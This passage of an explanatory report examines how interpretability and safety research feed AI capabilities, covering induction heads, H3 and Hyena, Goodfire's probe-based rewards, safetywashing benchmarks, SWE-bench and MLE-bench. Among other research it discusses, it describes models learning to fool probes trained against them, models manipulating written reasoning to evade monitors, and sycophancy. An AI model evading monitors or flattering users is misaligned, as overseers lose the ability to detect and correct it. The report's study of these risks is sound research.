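The first head labels each token with the one before it. The second, the induction head, is in a later layer. When the current token is m, it finds the earlier position labelled "after m" and copies the token there, 4, which makes 4 a more likely prediction. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction heads favour "sat on the mat".

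Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from the text in front of it. Users rely on this ability when they put a few examples of a task in the prompt. In the 34 transformers the researchers followed through training, induction heads formed in the same short period in which in-context learning improved sharply. Architecture changes that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when this improvement occurred. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was only correlational.

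Later work supports the idea for somewhat larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled every induction head in three models and gave them an artificial prediction task. The models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies how the heads form in a simplified transformer. It reports that the training time needed grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes training take about four times as long.

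### H3 and Hyena

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. State space models avoid this by updating a running summary of the text so far. In 2022 they in principle needed much less computation than transformers on long texts, but they were clearly worse at language.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two small tests to find out why. In the induction task, a model must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3, d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer "2". The researchers then designed a new layer, H3, that could pass both tests.

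The table gives their results. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, in this case web pages. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The recall scores come from two-layer models and the perplexities from models with about 125 million parameters.

| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
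|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces plus two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 plus two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3 combines two state space models. One keeps the most recent tokens, so the layer can detect that the 2 came right after an a. A multiplication then lets the 2 through to the other model, which stores it for the rest of the sequence. When another a appears, a second multiplication releases the stored 2. The first head in an induction circuit also keeps track of the preceding token.

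H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between Gated State Spaces and the transformer, so the recall tests had evidently revealed a real weakness. But the tests were an imperfect guide, because Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both and still predicted text slightly better.

The last two rows weaken the case that interpretability drove the improvement even more. With two attention layers added, Gated State Spaces also beat the transformer, and H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces shrank to 0.2 points. Attention layers can do the recalling, so H3's special design adds much less. A designer who had never heard of induction heads could have got most of the gain by combining an older kind of layer with a little attention.

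In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) made the tests harder by using larger vocabularies and much longer sequences. Their design, Hyena, generalises both H3 and Gated State Spaces. On sequences of 131,000 tokens it recalled the right answer 97.2% of the time, against 0.6% for H3. At 355 million parameters it almost matched a transformer's perplexity (9.2 against 9.1) with nearly 20% less computation, but a smaller version saved almost no computation. Hyena ran 100 times faster than an optimised form of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but was slower on texts of up to about 4,000 tokens.

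Poli and colleagues also found that designs ranked in the same order on the artificial tests as on real text. This may be the most useful thing they got from interpretability, because a team that trusts such tests can try ideas on two-layer models and save expensive training runs for the best ones.

Both teams acknowledge drawing on interpretability research. Fu and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues for the claim that tasks like these account for most in-context learning. Poli and colleagues describe their tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the two papers, quotes an acknowledgement that Hyena "would not have been possible without" such research, among other things.

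The papers credit other fields with most of the techniques they use. H3's multiplications come from linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation that attention requires, and its memory comes from state space models. Researchers were already using associative recall to test neural networks with added memory in 2014, years before anyone described induction heads. H3's training speed depends on FlashConv, an algorithm that Fu and colleagues wrote to suit the hardware. Hyena's long filters come from signal processing and from research on representing images and sounds with small networks. Interpretability research mainly contributed the diagnosis that state space models were bad at language because they were bad at recall. The diagnosis was good, but people who already had a recall test might have reached it without interpretability research.

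The forum post's author doubted that either design would bring powerful AI much closer or that this type of architecture would become the state of the art. That forecast now looks too confident. In December 2023, Tri Dao, who co-led the H3 project, and Albert Gu released Mamba, another state space design, and they too tested it on an induction task. Nvidia and IBM have since released language model products that combine Mamba layers with a few attention layers. Recall tests were only one influence on these designs.

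### Finding faults in training data

Preference training can teach a model things that nobody intended, because developers can't read hundreds of thousands of comparisons and foresee their combined effect. Normally they train the model, test it, and train again if they find a fault. *Predictive Data Debugging*, published in June 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, tries to predict the faults from the data. It forecasts which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen or weaken, and traces each one to the examples responsible.

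Goodfire tested the method on Olmo 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, which publishes its training data and intermediate versions. Preference training had improved Olmo's general abilities but had also made it more willing to answer harmful requests presented as fiction or as hypothetical questions. This was partly because the training data included comparisons in which the preferred answer complied with the request and the rejected one did not. Goodfire tested changes designed to reduce the problem without losing the general improvement. The method also found a behaviour that developers would be unlikely to test for, a growing willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

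Goodfire had earlier done something similar with OLMo 2 7B in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. Removing the examples behind a harmful behaviour and retraining the model significantly reduced that behaviour. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), at universities in China and Singapore, look for problems in candidate data before training on it. They average a base model's internal representations of the data and add the result to the model's activations, which can make the model show biases it would learn from the data.

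Tools like these should save developers some failed training runs, though none of these projects estimates the time saved. They also lower the alignment tax, since a developer can repair a safety fault and keep the rest of what the model learned. The Olmo case also resembles Ellul's pattern, because preference training began as a safety method and Goodfire used another safety method, interpretability, to repair one of its side effects.

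### Rewards from inside the model

Goodfire's larger ambition is to guide training while it happens. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, gives the example of a text that solves arithmetic problems in pirate-speak. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and starts talking like a pirate. McGrath wants to split each training update into parts with recognisable meanings, so that a developer can keep the arithmetic skill and discard the pirate-speak. He expects the approach to help with alignment and, by making use of feedback in plain language, to let models learn more from less data. If he is right, a developer would find it hard to get one of these benefits without the other.

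The first measured results concern hallucinations, false claims that a model makes up. Checking a claim usually takes a person or a second model with web search, which is too expensive to do millions of times. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used the activations of Gemma, a 12-billion-parameter open model from Google.

1. Gemma answered factual questions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the claims in its answers as supported or not, using web search.
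2. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take Gemma's activations as input, to find claims and estimate how likely each one was to be false.
3. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma could maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Further probes, running on an unchanged copy of the original Gemma, scored the retractions and corrections. These scores were the main part of the reward for reinforcement learning.

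The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. About 13 came from the retractions and corrections, and 35 from inserting them into the answer as Gemma wrote it, so that later sentences didn't build on the mistake. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by about 31% in the original Gemma, with no extra training, so using the probes only as a monitor gave more than half of the improvement.

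Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800 in computing, whereas Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,000. The probes also used information that Gemma did not express. Corrections chosen from 256 candidates using the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those chosen using Gemma's grades of its own corrections.

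The training added little general ability. Most benchmark scores moved by a point or less, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers, without the inserted corrections, to the original model's 50.9% of the time. Customers want fewer false claims, so the complete system is more useful than plain Gemma, but the improvement is much smaller than the one RLHF made to GPT-3.

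Goodfire reports a larger practical gain outside language models. Its *Understand and debug your AI model* says that feedback from a model's internals led the model to propose about 30% more viable candidate materials with the desired properties.

### Whether training spoils the check

If a developer trains a model until a probe for deception no longer reacts, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may now represent deception in a form that the probe misses. The developer can't tell which, and can no longer rely on the probe to find out. Ordinary training is slow and wasteful, as McGrath complains, but it doesn't directly reward a model for having activations that pass inspection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has discussed using interpretability as an independent test of finished models, which requires that developers not train against the test.

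McGrath accepts that simple versions fail in this way, because a model trained directly through a probe learns to fool it. His main reply is that the probes read an unchanged copy of the model. Training can't alter the copy's activations, so the model can earn a higher reward only by writing different text. Prasad and colleagues also ran the probes on the trained model's own activations, and the probes picked out good corrections about as well as before training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the experiment, concludes that it was easier for the model to change its behaviour than its representations.

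This is evidence against the strongest form of the worry, that any training on a probe ruins it. But it comes from one behaviour, one fairly small model and about 360 training steps, and the check on the trained model used a single run. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might change the result. A model could also learn to write text that misleads the unchanged copy, much as models learn to exploit a reward model. Accuracy is also probably an easy case. If other parts of training reward a behaviour, such as cheating on tests, hiding it from a probe may be easier for the model than giving it up.

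McGrath's other proposal is to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. The training tools must use little compute, but a developer can use slow and thorough ones for a single inspection before release. He says all such solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model. He also points out that the most successful tools rely on the same assumption about how networks represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade several.

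### How much interpretability has sped up AI

Most of the architectural progress behind today's models did not come from interpretability research. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* knew of other papers that credited interpretability for an advance, but none that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. When asked which additions to neural networks had lasted besides attention, the commenter named skip connections, better ways of encoding a token's position, and layer normalisation. Skip connections let information bypass a layer, and layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. All of these were in use before anyone had described an induction head. Commercial models with Mamba layers appeared after the comment, but they weaken its point only slightly because little of their design comes from interpretability.

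Another commenter replied that interpretability had led to just as few improvements in alignment, and that more papers had used it to pursue capabilities. Since alignment is harder and has fewer people working on it, this commenter expected capabilities researchers to get more out of each new finding. The same worry comes up in the debate over whether to publish such findings. A third commenter questioned this inference, arguing that one more way to improve capabilities adds little if there are already many easy ones, while a single workable approach to a hard alignment problem could be worth a great deal. This point about counterfactual effects is sound, and it fits H3, whose hybrid version was barely better than one made from older parts. But it helps interpretability's defenders only if someone finds a workable approach to alignment.

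The effect may have been small because researchers still understand so little about how models work. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that they understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Hilton was responding to Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who argues that researchers have mistaken orderly structures for tangled ones. Cammarata's example is a neuron in an old image-recognition model that seemed to react to cars and cats at random but was detecting a V shape they share. Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch. If Cammarata is right, past results are a poor guide to how useful interpretability will be for safety or capabilities.

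Using probes also takes much less understanding than designing a new architecture. Prasad and colleagues only had to know that Gemma's activations contained a usable signal about truth, not how Gemma produced it. The use of interpretability in training could therefore grow quickly even if Hilton's figure hardly changes.

Investors seem to expect growth. Goodfire raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, and announced its plans for guiding training at the same time. It now sells a platform for designing and debugging models, which it advertises in *Build AI models the way you write software*. McGrath says the company is not trying to build a self-improving superintelligence, but customers with other aims could use the same tools.

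In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI's leaders had talked to the company several times over the summer, while their staff were struggling to understand how OpenAI's own AI had caused security breaches. A safety failure created the demand, as Ellul would have predicted. Goodfire's work might also speed up OpenAI's model development, but Goodfire has so far shown the necessary results only on much smaller models.

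## Safety benchmarks and capability tests as targets for developers

A developer that trains a model against an interpretability probe may no longer be able to trust the probe. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored by a fixed method, have a similar weakness. Companies compare models by their benchmark scores, so developers soon try to raise their scores on popular benchmarks. Some of the many benchmarks that safety researchers have built give a "safety" score that a developer can raise simply by making the model more capable. Others measure a dangerous ability that customers often want, such as doing AI research without help.

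### How the safetywashing study worked

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of passing off better capabilities as progress on safety. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Researchers had mostly relied on verbal arguments about whether a safety goal was separate from capabilities. For example, one researcher might say that a truthful model is just an accurate one, and another might reply that an honest model can still be wrong. Ren and colleagues thought such arguments predicted very little, so they measured how much safety goals and capabilities overlap.

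1. They made a table *B* with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. They found the table's first principal component. This is the set of weights *w*, with squares adding up to 1, that spreads the models' weighted totals as widely as possible.
3. Each model's weighted total became its capabilities score: score<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *B<sub>ij</sub>* *w<sub>j</sub>*.
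4. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models without ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models take two capability tests and two safety tests, with these invented results:

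| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −1.67 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 35 | 40 | −1.39 | 28 | 85 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 0.00 | 41 | 70 |
| D | 65 | 75 | 1.17 | 55 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 1.89 | 52 | 65 |

If two capability tests agree, each gets a weight of 1/√2. Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average in mathematics and 0.95 below in reading, so its score is −2.36/√2, or −1.67. The truthfulness ranking is the same as the capability ranking, except that A and B are swapped, as are D and E. Four models therefore differ by one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), the rank differences are 1, 3, 1, 3 and 2, so Σ*d*² is 24 and ρ = −0.2.

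Ren and colleagues would report these correlations as 80% and −20%, and they call anything below 40% low. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The truthfulness test in the example therefore behaves like a third capability test.

### Which benchmarks tracked capabilities

The study covered 27 base models and 26 chat models. A single component accounted for 78.3% of the variance in capability scores among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. The table shows some of the results for chat models.

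| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
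| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing despite the jailbreak | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

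Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capabilities. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure what RLHF trains for, and they also correlated strongly with the computing power used in training (79.8% and 61.5%). A company can therefore improve its "alignment" score by training a bigger model. The study included QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. GPQA's difficult science questions were written for that purpose, but they are also an obvious test of how much a model knows.

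The negative result for WMDP follows from its scoring, since each correct answer counts against the model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues more generally that safety benchmarks judge a model's potential for harm. By that reasoning, GPT-5 could score worse than GPT-2 because it could help to design a weapon. The sycophancy result is more worrying, because nothing in the scoring forces capable models to flatter their users.

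Whether a safety benchmark tracks capability sometimes depends more on how it is scored than on what it tests. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always gives 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

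They also give an example of safetywashing by Google DeepMind. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions that invite stereotyped answers and plain comprehension questions. Google DeepMind reported results on the comprehension questions as a safety metric, although the benchmark's makers had explained that those questions were for comparison.

### Does the correlation come from the benchmark or the models?

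These correlations describe the models that companies had released by 2024. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two could rise together even if neither affects the other. If developers started to remove knowledge about weapons from their best models, WMDP's correlation might turn positive even if its questions stayed the same. A researcher could also get the result they wanted by choosing which models to include.

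Ren and colleagues partly address this by advising researchers to recheck the correlations as training methods change. They use the figures mainly to predict which safety problems will shrink as models grow, so that safety researchers can work on the others. For this purpose, it matters why a problem is shrinking. If truthfulness improved because people worked on it, and those people move to other problems because it is improving, the improvement may stop.

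The figures also provide little evidence about whether a particular safety project speeds up AI, because they compare different models. A method that makes one model more truthful may leave its other abilities unchanged, even if TruthfulQA scores correlate strongly with capabilities across models. Testing the same model with and without the method would show whether it does. Ren and colleagues report that researchers have proposed norms for this kind of testing, but that people drift away from them once a metric is popular. They make a better case that money and credit meant for safety can end up supporting capabilities work. They suggest that this happens through company publicity, grant applications, and a habit of treating anything a safety team publishes as safety research, but they do not estimate how often.

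### Results for newer models

Ren also led *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether a model will state something it doesn't believe under pressure. Across 27 models, the paper found that training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with factual accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. This result supports the idea that careful design can separate a safety property from capabilities, and it shows how much TruthfulQA had mixed the two.

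*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) came closer to repeating the original analysis. It tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a code editor. It measured capability by combining MMLU with GPQA, although GPQA was built for safety experiments.

One of their benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what an agent did and label each one safe or unsafe. The official score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU. When Wang and colleagues counted only how often a model recognised harmless records, the correlation was 0.16. The official score is also seriously flawed because a program that always answers "unsafe" would get 0.69 and beat five of the 21 real models. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models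 in the comparison, got the best AgentHarm score.

Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and only 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues added newer models, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks changed to −0.16 and the one with resisting jailbreaks to 0.34, though the changes could be due to chance. Small samples are a problem throughout this kind of work. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared among 18. Ren and colleagues had only 26 chat models, so their middling correlations are somewhat uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain those above 80%.

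*One Capability or Many?* (2026) supports the objection about past models more directly. It reports that one component explains 79.4% of the variance across twelve benchmarks, similar to the 2024 result. But scores on all twelve rise steeply with a model's release date, so the data fit either one underlying capability or several that happened to improve together.

Developers also seem to have some control over their models' combination of capability and safety. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #66*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly all general capability benchmarks in late 2025 but trailed other leading models on safety, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly less capable and came first on safety.

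### SWE-bench Verified

Tests for dangerous abilities raise a different problem, because everyone agrees that they measure capabilities. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling severe risks, OpenAI uses such tests to decide how risky a model is. One of the risks is a model that can act on its own, which includes being able to do software engineering.

OpenAI measured this ability partly with SWE-bench, which academic researchers had released in 2023. Each task describes a problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model must change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. Some tasks were practically impossible, including one that required the exact wording of a warning message that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI worried that such faults made models look less capable, and so less dangerous, than they were. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*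 (OpenAI, 2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 tasks. The team discarded 68.3% of them and chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o had scored 16% on the original benchmark, and the same model scored 33.2% on the new set.

The improvements that made SWE-bench Verified a better warning also made it a better target for developers, because a company that wants to improve its coding model needs a test that marks correct solutions as correct. By February 2026, the benchmark had become standard in announcements of new models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) lists SWE-bench among the benchmarks that AI companies love to quote.

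OpenAI stopped reporting the score that month. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so staff examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been trained on some of the answers. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and the official solution. This training may not have been deliberate, since the solutions come from public code. Memorising old bug fixes doesn't make a model better at new ones, so a contaminated benchmark may make a company's models look better without speeding up AI.

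OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and the leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated, with help from AI agents in finding the faults, that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Each repair created a need for the next, and the technology under test became one of the tools for repairing the test, a pattern Ellul would have recognised.

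OpenAI's safety work probably made only a modest difference here. SWE-bench was already popular in August 2024, and companies wanted to sell coding assistants anyway. Without the Verified version, they would have competed on a noisier test or cleaned it up themselves.

### MLE-bench

OpenAI's researchers built their next test, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a given set of data. An agent gets up to 24 hours for each competition and earns a medal if its result would have placed high enough against the human entrants. The best system in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of competitions.

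Chan and colleagues wanted to understand the risk that automated engineers would speed up AI research, and they proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use the benchmark in their safety policies. They warned that agents able to improve their own training code might advance faster than people could make them safe. They still published the benchmark, to help research into agents' abilities and make the risk more visible.

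*MLE-Bench*'s public leaderboard soon attracted competitors. By February 2026, the best agents without known access to leaked answers won medals in 61% of competitions. Disarray reached 78%, but its makers acknowledged that it had used leaked answers. Better underlying models explain only part of the progress. Famou-Agent rose from 44% to 60% between October and December 2025 while using the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its makers must have improved the software around the model.

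Companies also used the rankings for publicity. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot* celebrated the result of Famou-Agent, from the Chinese company Baidu, alongside the agent's uses in banking and car manufacturing. In *MARS*, Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at Google's Cloud AI Research group advertised their agent as "Ranked #1 (Feb 2026)". Their slides called machine-learning engineering a critical bottleneck in automating AI research, the development that OpenAI's researchers had built the benchmark to warn people about.

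Others have trained models on tasks from MLE-bench itself. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes training a model with only 3 billion parameters on 12 of the tasks. The trained model beat much larger ones on eight of the 12, though the researchers had picked tasks on which it could already produce a valid answer. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) used the benchmark's 22 easiest tasks for training.

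*AceGRPO* (2026) and *MLExpert* (2026) are more important for the speed of AI research. Both projects trained on similar competitions, left out any that overlapped with MLE-bench, and used MLE-bench to measure success. Leaving out the overlap avoids memorised answers, so a higher score is better evidence of general skill. Both papers openly optimise for a test that OpenAI built as a warning. They are not evidence that the test made much difference to the largest developers, who have their own reasons to automate their engineering and publish little about the tasks they train on. DSBench, a rival benchmark of Kaggle competitions, appeared at about the same time, so agents would have had a similar test even without MLE-bench.

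### METR's time horizons and tests of AI research

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, tried to give capabilities a unit that people outside the field could understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. The calculation fits a curve of the form

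P(success) = σ(β(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*))

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.7, a model with a horizon of 110 minutes, roughly o3's result, succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 28 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR had chosen the tasks to indicate abilities that could help with AI research, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains.

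There is less sign of developers training towards METR's time horizon measure. METR runs the tests itself and has kept many of the tasks private, and engineers can learn little about what to fix from a single figure taken from a fitted curve. Forecasting has been the measure's main use. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes an earlier prediction that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Early that year, Claude Opus 4.6 was already estimated at about 12 hours, and the test had nearly run out of tasks that were hard enough.

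A rising curve may encourage investors as much as it alarms regulators, so even a test that nobody trains on could speed up AI a little. The curve is also less regular than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

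Newer benchmarks test AI research more directly. Rank and six co-authors (2026) introduced *PostTrainBench*, which tests whether an agent can independently turn a base model into a useful assistant, the work that RLHF made famous. They hope the benchmark will help people track the automation of AI research and study its risks. *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues in a project involving Microsoft, tests whether agents can design and run reinforcement learning for other models. They built it because existing benchmarks did not test this skill. Companies thus have ordinary engineering reasons to build such tests, so developers would still have a target without the versions built for safety.

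Some tests from safety organisations measure work that customers already pay for. The Center for AI Safety helped create the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects. According to the center's *AISN #76*, the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% eight months later, set by Anthropic's Fable 5.

### The use of the same tests for caution

Governments had little evidence of their own about AI capabilities before they began testing. The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Ministers can use that figure when judging whether AI is becoming dangerous.

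Test results have also led companies to take precautions. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. But companies mostly interpret their own results. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that the tests companies publish often fail to justify their conclusions about safety, and calls for more thorough testing and real accountability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also finds that models master benchmarks in months that were supposed to stay difficult for years. A policy that depends on such a benchmark may stop providing warnings before anyone agrees on a replacement.

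Whether a test meant as a warning becomes a target for developers seems to depend largely on whether customers want the ability it measures. No company gains by advertising that its model can explain how to culture a dangerous virus, so a biological-weapons test can remain a warning even after it becomes well known. Skill at software engineering and AI research is both dangerous and profitable, and developers would pursue it without any test, but test makers can still choose how much to help them. Publishing the tasks, as OpenAI did with MLE-bench, lets outsiders check the results but also gives developers something to practise on. Keeping the tasks private helps developers less, but everyone else then has to trust the tester.

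## AI systems that do alignment research

OpenAI built MLE-bench to warn about AI systems that can do AI research. Several AI companies are also counting on that ability to solve alignment. They plan to build AI systems that do alignment research better and faster than people and align their successors. This plan cannot start without more capable models, whereas RLHF made models more useful partly as a side effect.

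### OpenAI's plan, 2022 to 2026

In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that nobody knew how to align AI systems of unlimited ability. They expected a solution to be very hard to find, so they aimed to build a system that could look for one better than people could. It would need only human-level ability in the relevant fields, which should make it easier to align than a system much smarter than people. They also believed that alignment research is much easier to check than to produce, so human researchers could gradually move from doing the research to reviewing it.

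OpenAI's 2022 post "Our Approach to Alignment Research" proposes training AI systems to do alignment research. The post acknowledges a serious weakness in this plan, which is that the least capable model that can help with alignment may already be too dangerous to use without the solution it is supposed to find.

A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to carry out the plan. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, and hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled its compute commitment.

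OpenAI still plans to automate alignment research, but alignment is no longer the automated researcher's only job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The company says it already has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. This measures how long the agents ran, and OpenAI does not expect research to speed up by the same amount. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

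In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes progress on alignment as "very intertwined with general AI progress". His examples include RLHF and monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Such monitoring became useful only once there were reasoning models. He also reports that it is becoming less reliable, because newer models are better at manipulating their reasoning and can solve more problems without writing any. This fits the last step of the critics' argument, in which stronger models make existing safety methods less effective.

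Pachocki's strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it answers powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument isn't circular if somebody else will build the dangerous systems anyway, but every developer can say this about its rivals, which makes it an example of the competitive pressure that Dafoe described. Pachocki does not treat the argument as decisive, and in the same essay he calls for developers to slow down until they have common safety standards.

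### Weak teachers and strong students

Leike moved to Anthropic, where he helped to run one of the first large tests of the idea. People may one day have to supervise models that know more than they do. Researchers imitate this by letting a weak model teach a strong one, and measure how much of the strong model's ability survives the bad teaching:

performance gap recovered = (*student* − *teacher*) / (*ceiling* − *teacher*)

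The ceiling is the strong model's score when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered three-quarters of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling.

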